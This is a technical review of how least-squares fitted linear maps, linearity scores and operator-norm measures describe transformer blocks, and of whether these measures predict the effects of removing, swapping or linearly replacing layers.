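Least squares finds the matrix A that minimises the sum of ‖y − Ax‖² over all recorded pairs of input x and output y, each with its mean subtracted. This matrix can differ from the derivative at every input. For example, a ReLU neuron has a derivative of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, but if its input follows a normal distribution centred on zero, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1/2.

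That slope is the average of the derivatives. By Stein's lemma, the fitted matrix equals the average Jacobian whenever the inputs are normally distributed and fully determine the output. Neither condition holds for a real block, because a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest and attention makes the output depend on other tokens. Fernando and Guitchounts avoided the second problem by giving each block a single token, but that isn't possible in a regression on full texts.

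Suppose attention copies information from "New" to "York" whenever the two appear together. Regression can predict the copied information from the vector for "York", because "York" usually follows "New". But changing the vector for "York" would not change the vector for "New". A fitted matrix therefore mixes the effect of a token's vector with the effects of anything in the context that correlates with that vector.

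One advantage of the fitted matrix over R is that it can reproduce updates, whereas R maps each input to zero. If every input has the same length r, the Pre-Norm branch Wx/|x| equals Wx/r, and regression finds W/r, which is also the branch's detached Jacobian.

The skip connection has a simple effect on the fit. If y = x + f(x), then

y − Ax = f(x) − (A − I)x

so the matrix that best predicts the output is the identity plus the matrix that best predicts the update. Researchers can subtract the identity before or after fitting and get the same result. This no longer holds for ridge regression, which penalises large entries. Applied to the output, the penalty pulls A towards zero and therefore away from the identity. Applied to the update, it pulls the fitted branch towards zero.

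### The linearity score

The best-known use of fitted maps is by Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They studied decoders, the kind of transformer that generates text, from families including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. Let X and Y hold the vectors from two adjacent layers, one row per token, with the column means subtracted. Dividing each matrix by its Frobenius norm gives X̃ and Ỹ, and the linearity score is

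1 − min ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

where the minimum is over all square matrices A. The score is the share of the variance in Y that the best linear map accounts for.

The scores were close to 0.99, hence the paper's title. But when Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the previous layer's vectors, leaving only the updates, the scores fell significantly. They attributed the high scores partly to each block's update being small compared with the residual stream.

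Suppose the updates have a tenth of the norm of the inputs, are orthogonal to them, and cannot be predicted from them. If ‖X‖² is 1, then ‖Y‖² is 1.01. The best map from X to Y is the identity, which leaves an error of 0.01 and scores 1 − 0.01/1.01, or 0.990. The best map from X to the updates alone scores 0. A regression can therefore score 0.99 without finding anything about the branch.

More generally, if s is the score for the updates F alone,

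score with skip = 1 − (1 − s) ‖F‖² / ‖Y‖²

If the updates were completely unpredictable, the score with the skip would be 0.80 for updates half as large as the inputs and 0.50 for updates as large as the inputs.

The paper's abstract attributes the fall in linearity to "a consistently low transformer layer output norm". Small updates explain why the score is high with the skip included, but the score without the skip is low because the updates are hard to predict linearly. Their size can't explain that low score. The formula divides by the norm, so making every update ten times larger would leave the score unchanged.

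### The identity map as a baseline

A score that includes the skip connection needs to be compared with the score of the identity map, which predicts that the output equals the input. For a single block, the identity map's error is the update, apart from the mean. The score for the updates is therefore the fraction of the identity map's error that the fitted map removes, so it already includes this comparison.

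Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, had already made the comparison explicitly, for jumps between any two layers. They fitted maps on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 3,000 others, using a 48-block GPT-2 and a 24-block BERT, a model that fills in masked words. In both models, the fitted maps predicted later vectors better than the identity did. Yom Din and colleagues concluded that transformers have more linear structure than the skip connections alone explain.

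In BERT, the identity map failed between most layers. They took this as a sign that every block changes its input substantially, but a shift or rescaling shared by all vectors could also explain it. BERT normalises after each addition and then applies a learned scale and shift to every coordinate. If a block moves all vectors by the same amount, the identity map does badly even though the differences between vectors have not changed. This could matter a great deal in their test, which used only vectors for masked words, because such vectors probably have much in common. Letting the baseline add a constant vector and rescale each coordinate would separate these simple changes from more complicated ones.

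### Scores during pretraining and fine-tuning

Razzhigaev and colleagues report that linearity falls during pretraining and rises during fine-tuning, a contrast they call paradoxical. But the fall is in the score with the skip, averaged over layers, while the rise is in the score for the updates alone.

The score with the skip can fall just because the updates get larger. Suppose a linear map always explains half the variance of the updates, and the updates are orthogonal to the inputs. If the updates grow from a tenth to three tenths of the input's norm, the score with the skip falls from 0.995 to 0.959, although the branch is as linear as before. The pretraining result therefore doesn't show that the branches became less linear.

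Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on three language-understanding tasks and on reward modelling, which trains a model to score answers. The update score, which describes the branches, rose in all 28 combinations, by between 0.004 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.382 for OPT-1.3B. Some increases are too close to their reported uncertainty to mean much, such as 0.081 ± 0.070 for Llama 2 7B on one task, but the direction is consistent.

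In another experiment, they trained small models with an extra penalty that pushed the vectors of adjacent layers to point in similar directions. They designed the penalty to make the layers less linear, and the linearity without the skip did go down. They still call this drop contradictory, because the penalty also makes those vectors more similar, and they suggest that the models compensated with more nonlinear processing. The two effects are compatible whether or not their explanation is right, because the penalty acts on how far an update turns the stream, while the score depends on how well a linear map predicts the update.

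### How linear the MLP branches are

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted linear maps to the MLP branch. They predict the MLP's output before the addition, so they exclude the skip connection. Their input is the vector after normalisation, so the fitted matrix also lacks the normalisation derivative that R contains. Whipp used about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per block and kept a fifth of them for testing. The table gives the share of variance explained on the test tokens (R²) in three small models, each with 12 blocks and vectors of length 768.

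| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The averages are 0.57, 0.79 and 0.59, so these branches are neither close to linear nor mostly unpredictable. The pattern across blocks hardly changed when Whipp repeated the fits on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles. Individual values are less certain. For example, GPT-2's block 10 scored 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with twice as many tokens, and 0.43 when Whipp averaged over five splits of the data.

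The fitting method also matters. Whipp first trained a linear map for GPT-2's block 1 by gradient descent, and after 3,000 steps it explained only 25% of the variance. The exact least-squares solution explained 95%. Gradient descent had not converged because the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

Whipp concludes that linearity is learned and does not come from the architecture, because GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have very different scores despite having the same size and activation function, GELU. GELU therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the architectures also differ in other ways. Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel and encodes token positions differently. Whipp did not measure untrained models, which would test the conclusion directly.

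If the weights are random and the inputs are normally distributed around zero, we estimate that a linear map would explain between about 70% and 100% of the variance of a GELU MLP, depending on the size of the weights. For a SwiGLU MLP, it would explain at most about 32%, and close to nothing if the weights are small. The architecture therefore has a strong effect before training. GPT-2's middle blocks are well below the range for random GELU weights, and every block of llama-160m, which uses SwiGLU, is above the range for random SwiGLU weights. Training seems to have made GPT-2's middle blocks less linear and llama-160m's blocks more linear. Real inputs are not normally distributed, so measured scores for untrained models could change these conclusions.

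### When a few coordinates determine the score

R² gives the most weight to the coordinates that vary most. If one coordinate has a variance of 10,000 and 99 others have a variance of 1, a map that predicts only the large one scores 0.99.

Whipp found this in GPT-2's block 2, which has the highest score in the table. The median R² across its individual output coordinates was only 0.16, and a rank-one matrix was enough to reach 90% of the full map's score. Block 0 of Pythia-160m has a lower overall score, 0.92, but its median was 0.89, and reaching 90% of the full map's score took a matrix of rank 376. A linear map therefore describes most of what Pythia's block does, but captures only one dominant direction in the output of GPT-2's block.

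Whipp also tried two blocks of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B. In both, the overall R² was between 0.04 and 0.07 and the median was negative. Too little training data could partly explain the low scores. With vectors of length 2,048 and 12,000 training tokens (the low end of the study's token range), a linear map fitted to pure noise would have an R² of about −0.21 on new tokens. Whipp treats the TinyLlama result as only a rough indication.

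To find out what the linear maps missed, Whipp added products of pairs of linear functions. These raised R² by less than 0.01 in the typical block and by 0.13 at most. Whipp infers that the missing part isn't a simple product. But the test allowed only 16 products, while each SwiGLU in llama-160m has 3,072 neurons that each multiply two functions, so the missing part could still be many small products.

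*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) fitted similar maps to the MLPs of six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. It reported how replacing the MLPs affects predictions, but not how well the maps fit.

### Whole blocks in a larger model

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, fitted linear maps to each whole block's output minus its input, which excludes the skip connection but includes attention. In Mistral 7B, R² was 0.17 for the first block, 0.58 for block 15 and 0.93 for the last. Salfati's interpretation is that early blocks build features nonlinearly and late blocks refine them almost linearly.

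The scores are hard to interpret because they were computed on the same data used for fitting. With 8,192 tokens and 4,096-dimensional vectors, ordinary least squares would explain about half the variance of random noise. The first block's score is much lower than that, so the ridge penalty probably limited the fit. A penalty of fixed size has the most effect when the input vectors have small norms, as they usually do before the first block. If Salfati used the same penalty for every block, part of the rise in scores with depth may only reflect the growing norm of the residual stream.

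In GPT-2, Salfati's maps had an R² of about 0.95 at every block, which seems to conflict with Whipp's results for the same model. But the maps could only predict the directions that hold 95% of the variance in the updates, so 0.95 is roughly the highest possible score. A few high-variance directions may account for most of that score, as in block 2 of Whipp's survey.

### CAST and the rank of fitted maps

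Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, went beyond the quality of the fit and analysed the singular values of the fitted matrix. They collected vectors from 2,000 Wikipedia sequences in four models: GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. After subtracting the means, they computed

T = H⁺ H′

where H and H′ hold the vectors at two consecutive layers, one row per token, and H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H. The pseudoinverse acts as an inverse on the directions that the data covers and sends the others to zero, and T is a least-squares solution.

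Fu and colleagues measured the rank by counting singular values above a small fraction of the largest one, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts used an entropy-based effective rank. In GPT-2, the count was 728 out of 768 at layer 2, fell to 323 at layer 3, and rose gradually to 756 at layer 11. The count also dipped in the middle of the other two decoders, but it stayed high in RoBERTa. Fu and colleagues conclude that decoders compress information and then expand it, while encoders such as RoBERTa preserve it.

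They computed the singular values of T without first subtracting the identity. It isn't clear whether T contains the identity, because they describe the vectors as taken "after layer normalization but before residual connections". If this means that H′ holds branch outputs, T has no identity to subtract. If H and H′ hold the residual stream, as the formula suggests, T is the identity plus the fitted branch, and its rank is not the rank of what the layer has learned.

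With the skip included, a low rank would be surprising, since the branch would have to cancel the skip almost exactly in hundreds of directions. In a test on GPT-2's layer 3, only 507 singular values were larger than a hundred-millionth of the largest. The pseudoinverse is a more likely cause of the low rank. Numerical software usually discards directions along which the data varies much less than along the strongest one, so T sends them to zero whatever the layer does. Salfati found that two dimensions hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2's residual stream after block 3, and in Whipp's analysis, block 2 writes mostly along one direction. If a few very strong directions appear around this depth, they could produce the sudden drop at layer 3.

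The difference in rank between decoders and encoders could also come from either of two features. RoBERTa is the only encoder of the four models and the only one that normalises after each addition, which prevents the stream from growing as it does in the others.

Fu and colleagues also report that the fit gets worse with depth. Their residual norm for GPT-2 rises from 10.89 at layer 0 to 38.40 at layer 11, which they interpret as increasing nonlinearity. Their formula divides the norm of the error by the norm of the output, and this ratio can't exceed 1 for a least-squares fit to centred data. If the numbers are percentages, the map still explains about 85% of the variance at the last layer. If they are absolute errors, they would tend to grow with the residual stream even if the fit were equally good. In both cases, they don't compare the fit with the identity map, so larger updates could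 also explain the rise.

### What the fitted matrix shows about the branch

A fitted matrix can score well and still have unreliable singular values. Suppose the inputs vary by about 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and the branch responds to neither. If noise in the data gives the fitted matrix an entry of 5 for the weak direction, the predictions are wrong by only 0.05, but the largest singular value of the fitted branch is 5 when it should be 0. This happens because prediction error weights each direction by how much the inputs vary along it, and singular values don't.

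Fu and colleagues' tests of their own method show how large this effect can be. The pseudoinverse and ridge regression had reconstruction errors of 0.0007 and 0.0011, but gave rank counts of 43.9 and 86.8. When the researchers resampled their data, the confidence interval for the condition number spanned two orders of magnitude. They prefer the pseudoinverse because its error is smaller, but such a small difference can't determine which rank is right.

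A fitted map is most useful for measuring how well one fixed matrix approximates a branch on ordinary text. The map should be scored on how well it predicts the update on new text, and the score should be reported with a median over coordinates. If both are high, the matrix describes the branch well along the directions in which the activations vary. Predicting how the branch responds to a change in any other direction requires its derivative. A map fitted to the full output must be compared with the identity map, because the score may be 0.99 even when regression can't predict the branch at all.

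## Whether these measures predict what happens when layers are changed

If a spectrum describes what a layer has learned, it should help predict what happens when someone changes that layer in a running model. The Schur surgery didn't test this, because it altered matrices computed from a model rather than the model itself. Other researchers have removed layers, replaced them with linear maps, swapped their positions, or held parts of the residual stream fixed, and then measured the effect on the model's output.

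### What each change does to the stream

Let two neighbouring blocks have residual operators R₁ and R₂, and let f₁ and f₂ be their updates for the same input x. Normally the second block receives x + f₁, so the pair's output is approximately x + f₁ + f₂ + R₂f₁. In the opposite order, the output is approximately x + f₁ + f₂ + R₁f₂. Swapping the blocks therefore changes the output by approximately R₁f₂ − R₂f₁.

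| Change | Immediate effect on the stream | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a block, leaving only its skip connection | −f(x) | Whether later layers need the update |
| Replace a block with a fitted matrix A | Ax − x − f(x) | Whether they need the part of the update that a linear map misses |
| Overwrite block 2's weights with block 1's | about f₁ − f₂ | Whether one block's update can stand in for another's |
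| Swap blocks 1 and 2 | about R₁f₂ − R₂f₁ | Whether the order matters |

Only the effect of the swap depends directly on the R of the changed blocks. The other three effects depend on updates, which R does not determine in a Pre-Norm branch. In all four cases, the later blocks multiply the effect by their full Jacobians, at least while the effect stays small.

### Swapping neighbouring layers

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares swapping two layers (interchange) with overwriting one layer's weights with another's (replacement). It measures damage by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

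The table suggests why interchange might do less harm. If both updates have length g and both residual operators have a spectral norm of s, interchange alters the stream by at most 2sg. Replacement alters it by the distance between the two updates, which is 1.41g if they are at right angles. A small s therefore favours interchange. A norm below 1 does not guarantee a smaller change, although Garcia considers it sufficient. With s = 0.75, the limit for interchange is 1.5g, which is more than 1.41g. If the two updates are nearly equal, replacement changes almost nothing, whatever s is.

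Garcia estimated the norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a direction by a matrix until the direction stops changing. To get each product, Garcia moved a layer's input by a small step (0.001) and measured the change in its output. Garcia used 20 iterations and 10 prompts per layer.

In GPT-2 Medium, the average norm is 17.7 in the first layer (layer 0). It falls from 1.82 in layer 1 to 0.75 in layer 20, then rises to 2.18 in the last layer. The average is below 1 in layers 14 to 22, but only layer 20 stays below 1 on every prompt. In Pythia-410M, the average comes near 1 only in layers 6 to 12, where it ranges from 1.05 to 1.53, and in layer 16, where it is 1.26. The other layers after layer 12 have norms between 2.0 and 12.3.

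The values below 1 must belong to R, not J. The spectral norm of J is at least 1 because LayerNorm removes a constant added to every entry, but the skip connection carries it through unchanged.

The estimates may also be too low. Finding the largest singular value requires multiplying alternately by R and its transpose, but small steps in the input give only products with R. Power iteration with R alone moves towards the largest eigenvalue. For the shear with a = 3, it would reach zero after two steps, although the largest singular value is 3. If Garcia used R alone, the published norms are only lower bounds. Vo and Tong's much larger values for the separate branches of the smaller GPT-2, typically 15 to 45, make this a serious possibility.

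Garcia found that interchange and replacement did similar damage in GPT-2 Medium, while in Pythia-410M replacement was worse by an average of 0.263 for neighbouring layers. This is the opposite of what the norms predict, which is that interchange should have its greatest advantage in GPT-2 Medium. The result is consistent with the algebra, because a large norm allows a swap to do great damage but doesn't require it. R₁f₂ and R₂f₁ may be small or may nearly cancel. A large norm therefore doesn't predict how much damage a swap will do.

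Garcia suggests that replacement does more harm in Pythia because later layers with large norms amplify the error, whereas in GPT-2 the error decays. This explanation confuses R with J. By Weyl's bound, a layer whose R has a norm of 0.75 could multiply the length of the error by anything from 0.25 to 1.75. Later layers would also amplify the error from a swap, so amplification alone can't explain the difference between the two tests.

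Garcia does not report a correlation between the norms and the damage, but the published numbers for GPT-2 Medium allow a rough comparison. The first and last layers have the largest norms, and replacements involving either of them did by far the most damage. The norms predict the damage much less well for the other layers. Nine of the ten most replaceable pairs are in layers 4 to 8, where the norms are between 1.28 and 1.47, although other layers have norms below 1. Removing layer 5 (norm 1.45) raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.1%, and removing layer 15 (norm 0.92) raised it by 5.4%.

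Garcia also writes that interchange did no more damage than replacement in any tested pair, but results from the models Garcia trained from scratch don't support this. In one with 152 million parameters, the average damage was 3.42 for interchange and 2.58 for replacement. Interchange usually did less damage than replacement for neighbouring layers, which are the only ones the algebra above covers.

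The damage from replacing or swapping layers was a better predictor of the damage from removing them. The rank correlation with removal damage was 0.78 for replacement and 0.62 for swapping in Qwen3-8B, and 0.64 and 0.48 in Pythia-1.4B. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation for replacement was −0.23, which means that removing the more replaceable pairs tended to do more damage, although Garcia counts this result as support.

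### Removing layers that barely turn the stream

A simpler rule is to remove the layers whose output is most similar to their input. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) found the consecutive layers that turned the last token's vector by the smallest angle, deleted them, and then fine-tuned the model briefly to repair the damage. Accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly level until they had removed about half of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Removing more layers reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

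The skip connection inflates the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. If an update is at right angles to the stream and r times as long, the similarity is 1/√(1 + r²). This is 0.995 for r = 0.1 and 0.89 for r = 0.5, while two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries would have a similarity close to zero. A high similarity, like a high linearity score, therefore mostly means that the update is short compared with the stream.

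A few large coordinates can inflate the cosine similarity further. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 and the rest of the vector has length 50. If a block kept that coordinate but replaced the rest with an unrelated vector of the same length, the similarity between its input and output would still be 0.9975.

Gromov and colleagues argue that deleting a layer with a small update should change the next layer's output only slightly. But the next block multiplies the missing update by I + R, so this holds only if R doesn't amplify it much. They also expected early deletions to do more harm, because more layers depend on the result. Their results fit this expectation. After fine-tuning, deleting the deepest layers except the last one worked almost as well as choosing layers by similarity, so the similarity scores added little to what depth alone predicts. Mathematical reasoning got worse with any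 amount of pruning, so a layer that can be deleted without lowering MMLU scores may still matter for other tasks.

Garcia tested a similar rule, Block Influence, on Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning. Removing the three layers it selected (2, 3 and 5) raised perplexity by 490%, compared with 40% for three randomly chosen layers. On Qwen3-8B, the same rule identified the best single layer to remove but did badly when Garcia removed five. A short update in an early layer can evidently have a large effect on later layers.

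### Replacing blocks with linear maps

Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the most linear layers of language models one after another. Perplexity rose less when they replaced the removed layers with linear maps trained to imitate them than when they only removed the layers. The extra training could account for part of this improvement, so the experiment doesn't isolate how much of each layer was linear. If they ranked the layers by the score that includes the skip connection, they also favoured removing layers with small updates, much as similarity pruning does.

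In *TOAST*, Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in image models. They replaced the same block either with the identity, which amounts to removing it, or with a matrix fitted on 500 images. They then trained a new classifier on the model's final vectors. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent, with blocks numbered from 0.

| Model and block | Original | Block removed | Linear map |
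|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-B, block 1 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 73.4 |
| DINO-B, block 6 | 74.5 | 28.8 | 73.0 |
| DeiT-S, block 1 | 73.9 | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| DeiT-S, block 3 | 73.9 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| DeiT-S, block 11 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 |

Removing block 6 lowers DINO-B's accuracy by 45.7 percentage points, and putting the linear map in its place recovers all but 1.5 of them. The later layers therefore depend on this block's update, but a linear approximation of it is enough. A much simpler map, such as a rescaling of some coordinates, might also be enough. Testing such maps would show how much of the full matrix is necessary.

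Replacing block 1 of DeiT-S with a linear map did more damage than removing the block. This is surprising, because on the data used for fitting, least squares always predicts a block's output at least as well as the identity does. Too little data probably isn't the reason, since the replacement was still poor with 4,000 images. The later layers may depend on directions that contribute little to the total prediction error, in which case a map could predict the block's output better and still do more damage.

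Which blocks are most sensitive to replacement depends on the model. When Cannistraci and colleagues replaced blocks with linear maps, DeiT models lost the most accuracy from replacing the earliest ones, up to 11.5 points on ImageNet in DeiT-S. DINOv2 models were generally most sensitive in late blocks, and the small version lost 17.0 points when its last block was replaced. The standard ViT models lost more at both ends than in the middle. The same patterns appeared on CIFAR-100, so they seem to come from the model and not the dataset. Late layers therefore aren't always the safest to remove.

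In ViT-L, a larger model, they also replaced blocks with small trained MLPs. An MLP with a skip connection did better than a plain one in all 18 comparisons. For example, when they replaced block 22, ImageNet accuracy was 77.1% with the skip and 74.2% without it. Removing the block gave 77.2%. The plain MLP probably did worse because it had to learn to copy its input within 300 training steps.

### Resolvent measures of attention heads

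The spectral norm is a crude summary of a non-normal matrix, so better measures might predict more. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, tested measures based on the resolvent, (zI − A)⁻¹, where z is a complex number and A is the matrix of attention weights in one head. A has a row for each token that attends and a column for each token attended to. It acts on token positions, whereas R acts on the coordinates of the residual stream.

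The resolvent is large when z is close to an eigenvalue of A. If A is non-normal, it can also be large elsewhere. The pseudospectrum for a small number ε is the set of points z at which the smallest singular value of zI − A is below ε. These are the eigenvalues that A could have after a change of norm less than ε. The Kreiss constant is

K(A) = sup (|z| − 1) ‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖

where the supremum is over all z with |z| > 1. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability (2026)* gives the theorem that makes this constant useful. If the powers of an n-by-n matrix stay bounded, their largest norm is at least K and at most e·n·K, where e is about 2.718. A large K is therefore a sign of the temporary growth that non-normal matrices can produce.

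Adding the identity to R gives J and shifts the whole pseudospectrum by 1, just as it shifts the eigenvalues. The Kreiss constant can change more, because it measures the resolvent relative to the fixed unit circle.

Attention also has a fixed component. Each row of A sums to 1, and the first token can attend only to itself. Whatever the head has learned, these two facts make the Kreiss constant at least √n, which is 11.3 for 128 tokens. Li therefore subtracts the matrix that gives all the attention to the first token and analyses the remainder, much as other researchers subtract the identity from J.

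Li held the three largest coordinates of Llama-3-8B's residual stream at zero or at their median in every layer. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, and the Kreiss constant of the remainder rose from 1.41 to 7.44. Holding three random coordinates fixed had almost no effect. Li describes a causal chain in which the large coordinates concentrate attention on the first token, and this attention keeps the Kreiss constant low. The intervention supports the first link, but the second follows largely from algebra. If a head gives all its attention to the first token, the remainder is zero and its Kreiss constant is 1 by definition.

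The same intervention on GPT-2 and Pythia-410m hardly changed attention to the first token and changed the Kreiss constants only slightly. Yet it raised the prediction loss by at least 4.5 in all three models, compared with at most 0.18 when applied to random coordinates. The Kreiss constant therefore did not reflect severe damage in two of the three models.

Li also compared how well resolvent measures predict the behaviour of attention heads with how well eigenvalues and standard statistics such as entropy do. Resolvent measures improved predictions of how long differences between tokens survive repeated mixing in all three models. In two models, they also helped identify heads that attend to the previous token. But neither set of features, nor the two combined, could predict which heads affect the model's output most when disabled. The share of variance explained was about zero in every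 model.

Li concludes that no summary of a single operator predicts causal importance, which seems to depend on how heads connect to one another. The result is strong evidence against the measures tested, but those measures use only the attention weights and leave out the value matrix V, so summaries of the full R could still predict causal importance better.

Li's analysis of many layers also mostly leaves out the skip connections. Without them, differences between tokens in GPT-2 shrink to about 0.0005 of their original size after 12 layers. When Li gave the skip connection and attention equal weight, the differences shrank to 0.41 of their original size. *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias (2026)* likewise finds that a theory with residual connections and a rough term for content closely predicts the measured influence of input tokens on outputs. An attention-only theory instead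 predicts that all influence collapses onto the first token.

### Why a local derivative can miss a large change

Removing a block can change the next block's input so much that the derivative no longer predicts the change in its update accurately. The earlier branch, for example, has an update of 0.8 at (3, 4). If the previous block supplied the second coordinate, removing that block changes the input to (3, 0), and the update falls to zero. The derivative at (3, 4) predicts a fall of only 0.29. It is accurate for small changes, but the update falls faster as the input moves towards (3, 0).

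Garcia ranked layers by the average size of the product of each weight and the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. This product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. In Qwen3-8B, layer 1 ranked as the least important, but removing it raised perplexity by 23%, compared with 6.6% for a random layer and 2.5% for the best choice. Removing layer 2 as well brought the increase to 423%. The ranking worked better in GPT-2 Medium, where removing the lowest-ranked layer raised perplexity by 6.3%, close to the 5.1% for the layer chosen by interchange.

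Layers also affect each other's importance. In GPT-2 Medium, removing only layer 5, 13 or 15 raises perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% or 5.4%, respectively. If these effects were independent, removing all three would raise it by about 18%, but the actual increase is 22.3%. A measure computed for one layer in the intact model can't include this interaction.

Removing a branch gradually would show how far the derivative can be trusted. Researchers could multiply the branch's output by 1 − t, increase t from 0 to 1, and compare the measured loss with the loss predicted from the derivatives at t = 0. The two losses must agree when t is very small. If they diverged at t = 0.1, the derivative would still describe how the model responds to small changes in the branch, but it would poorly predict the effect of removing the branch entirely.
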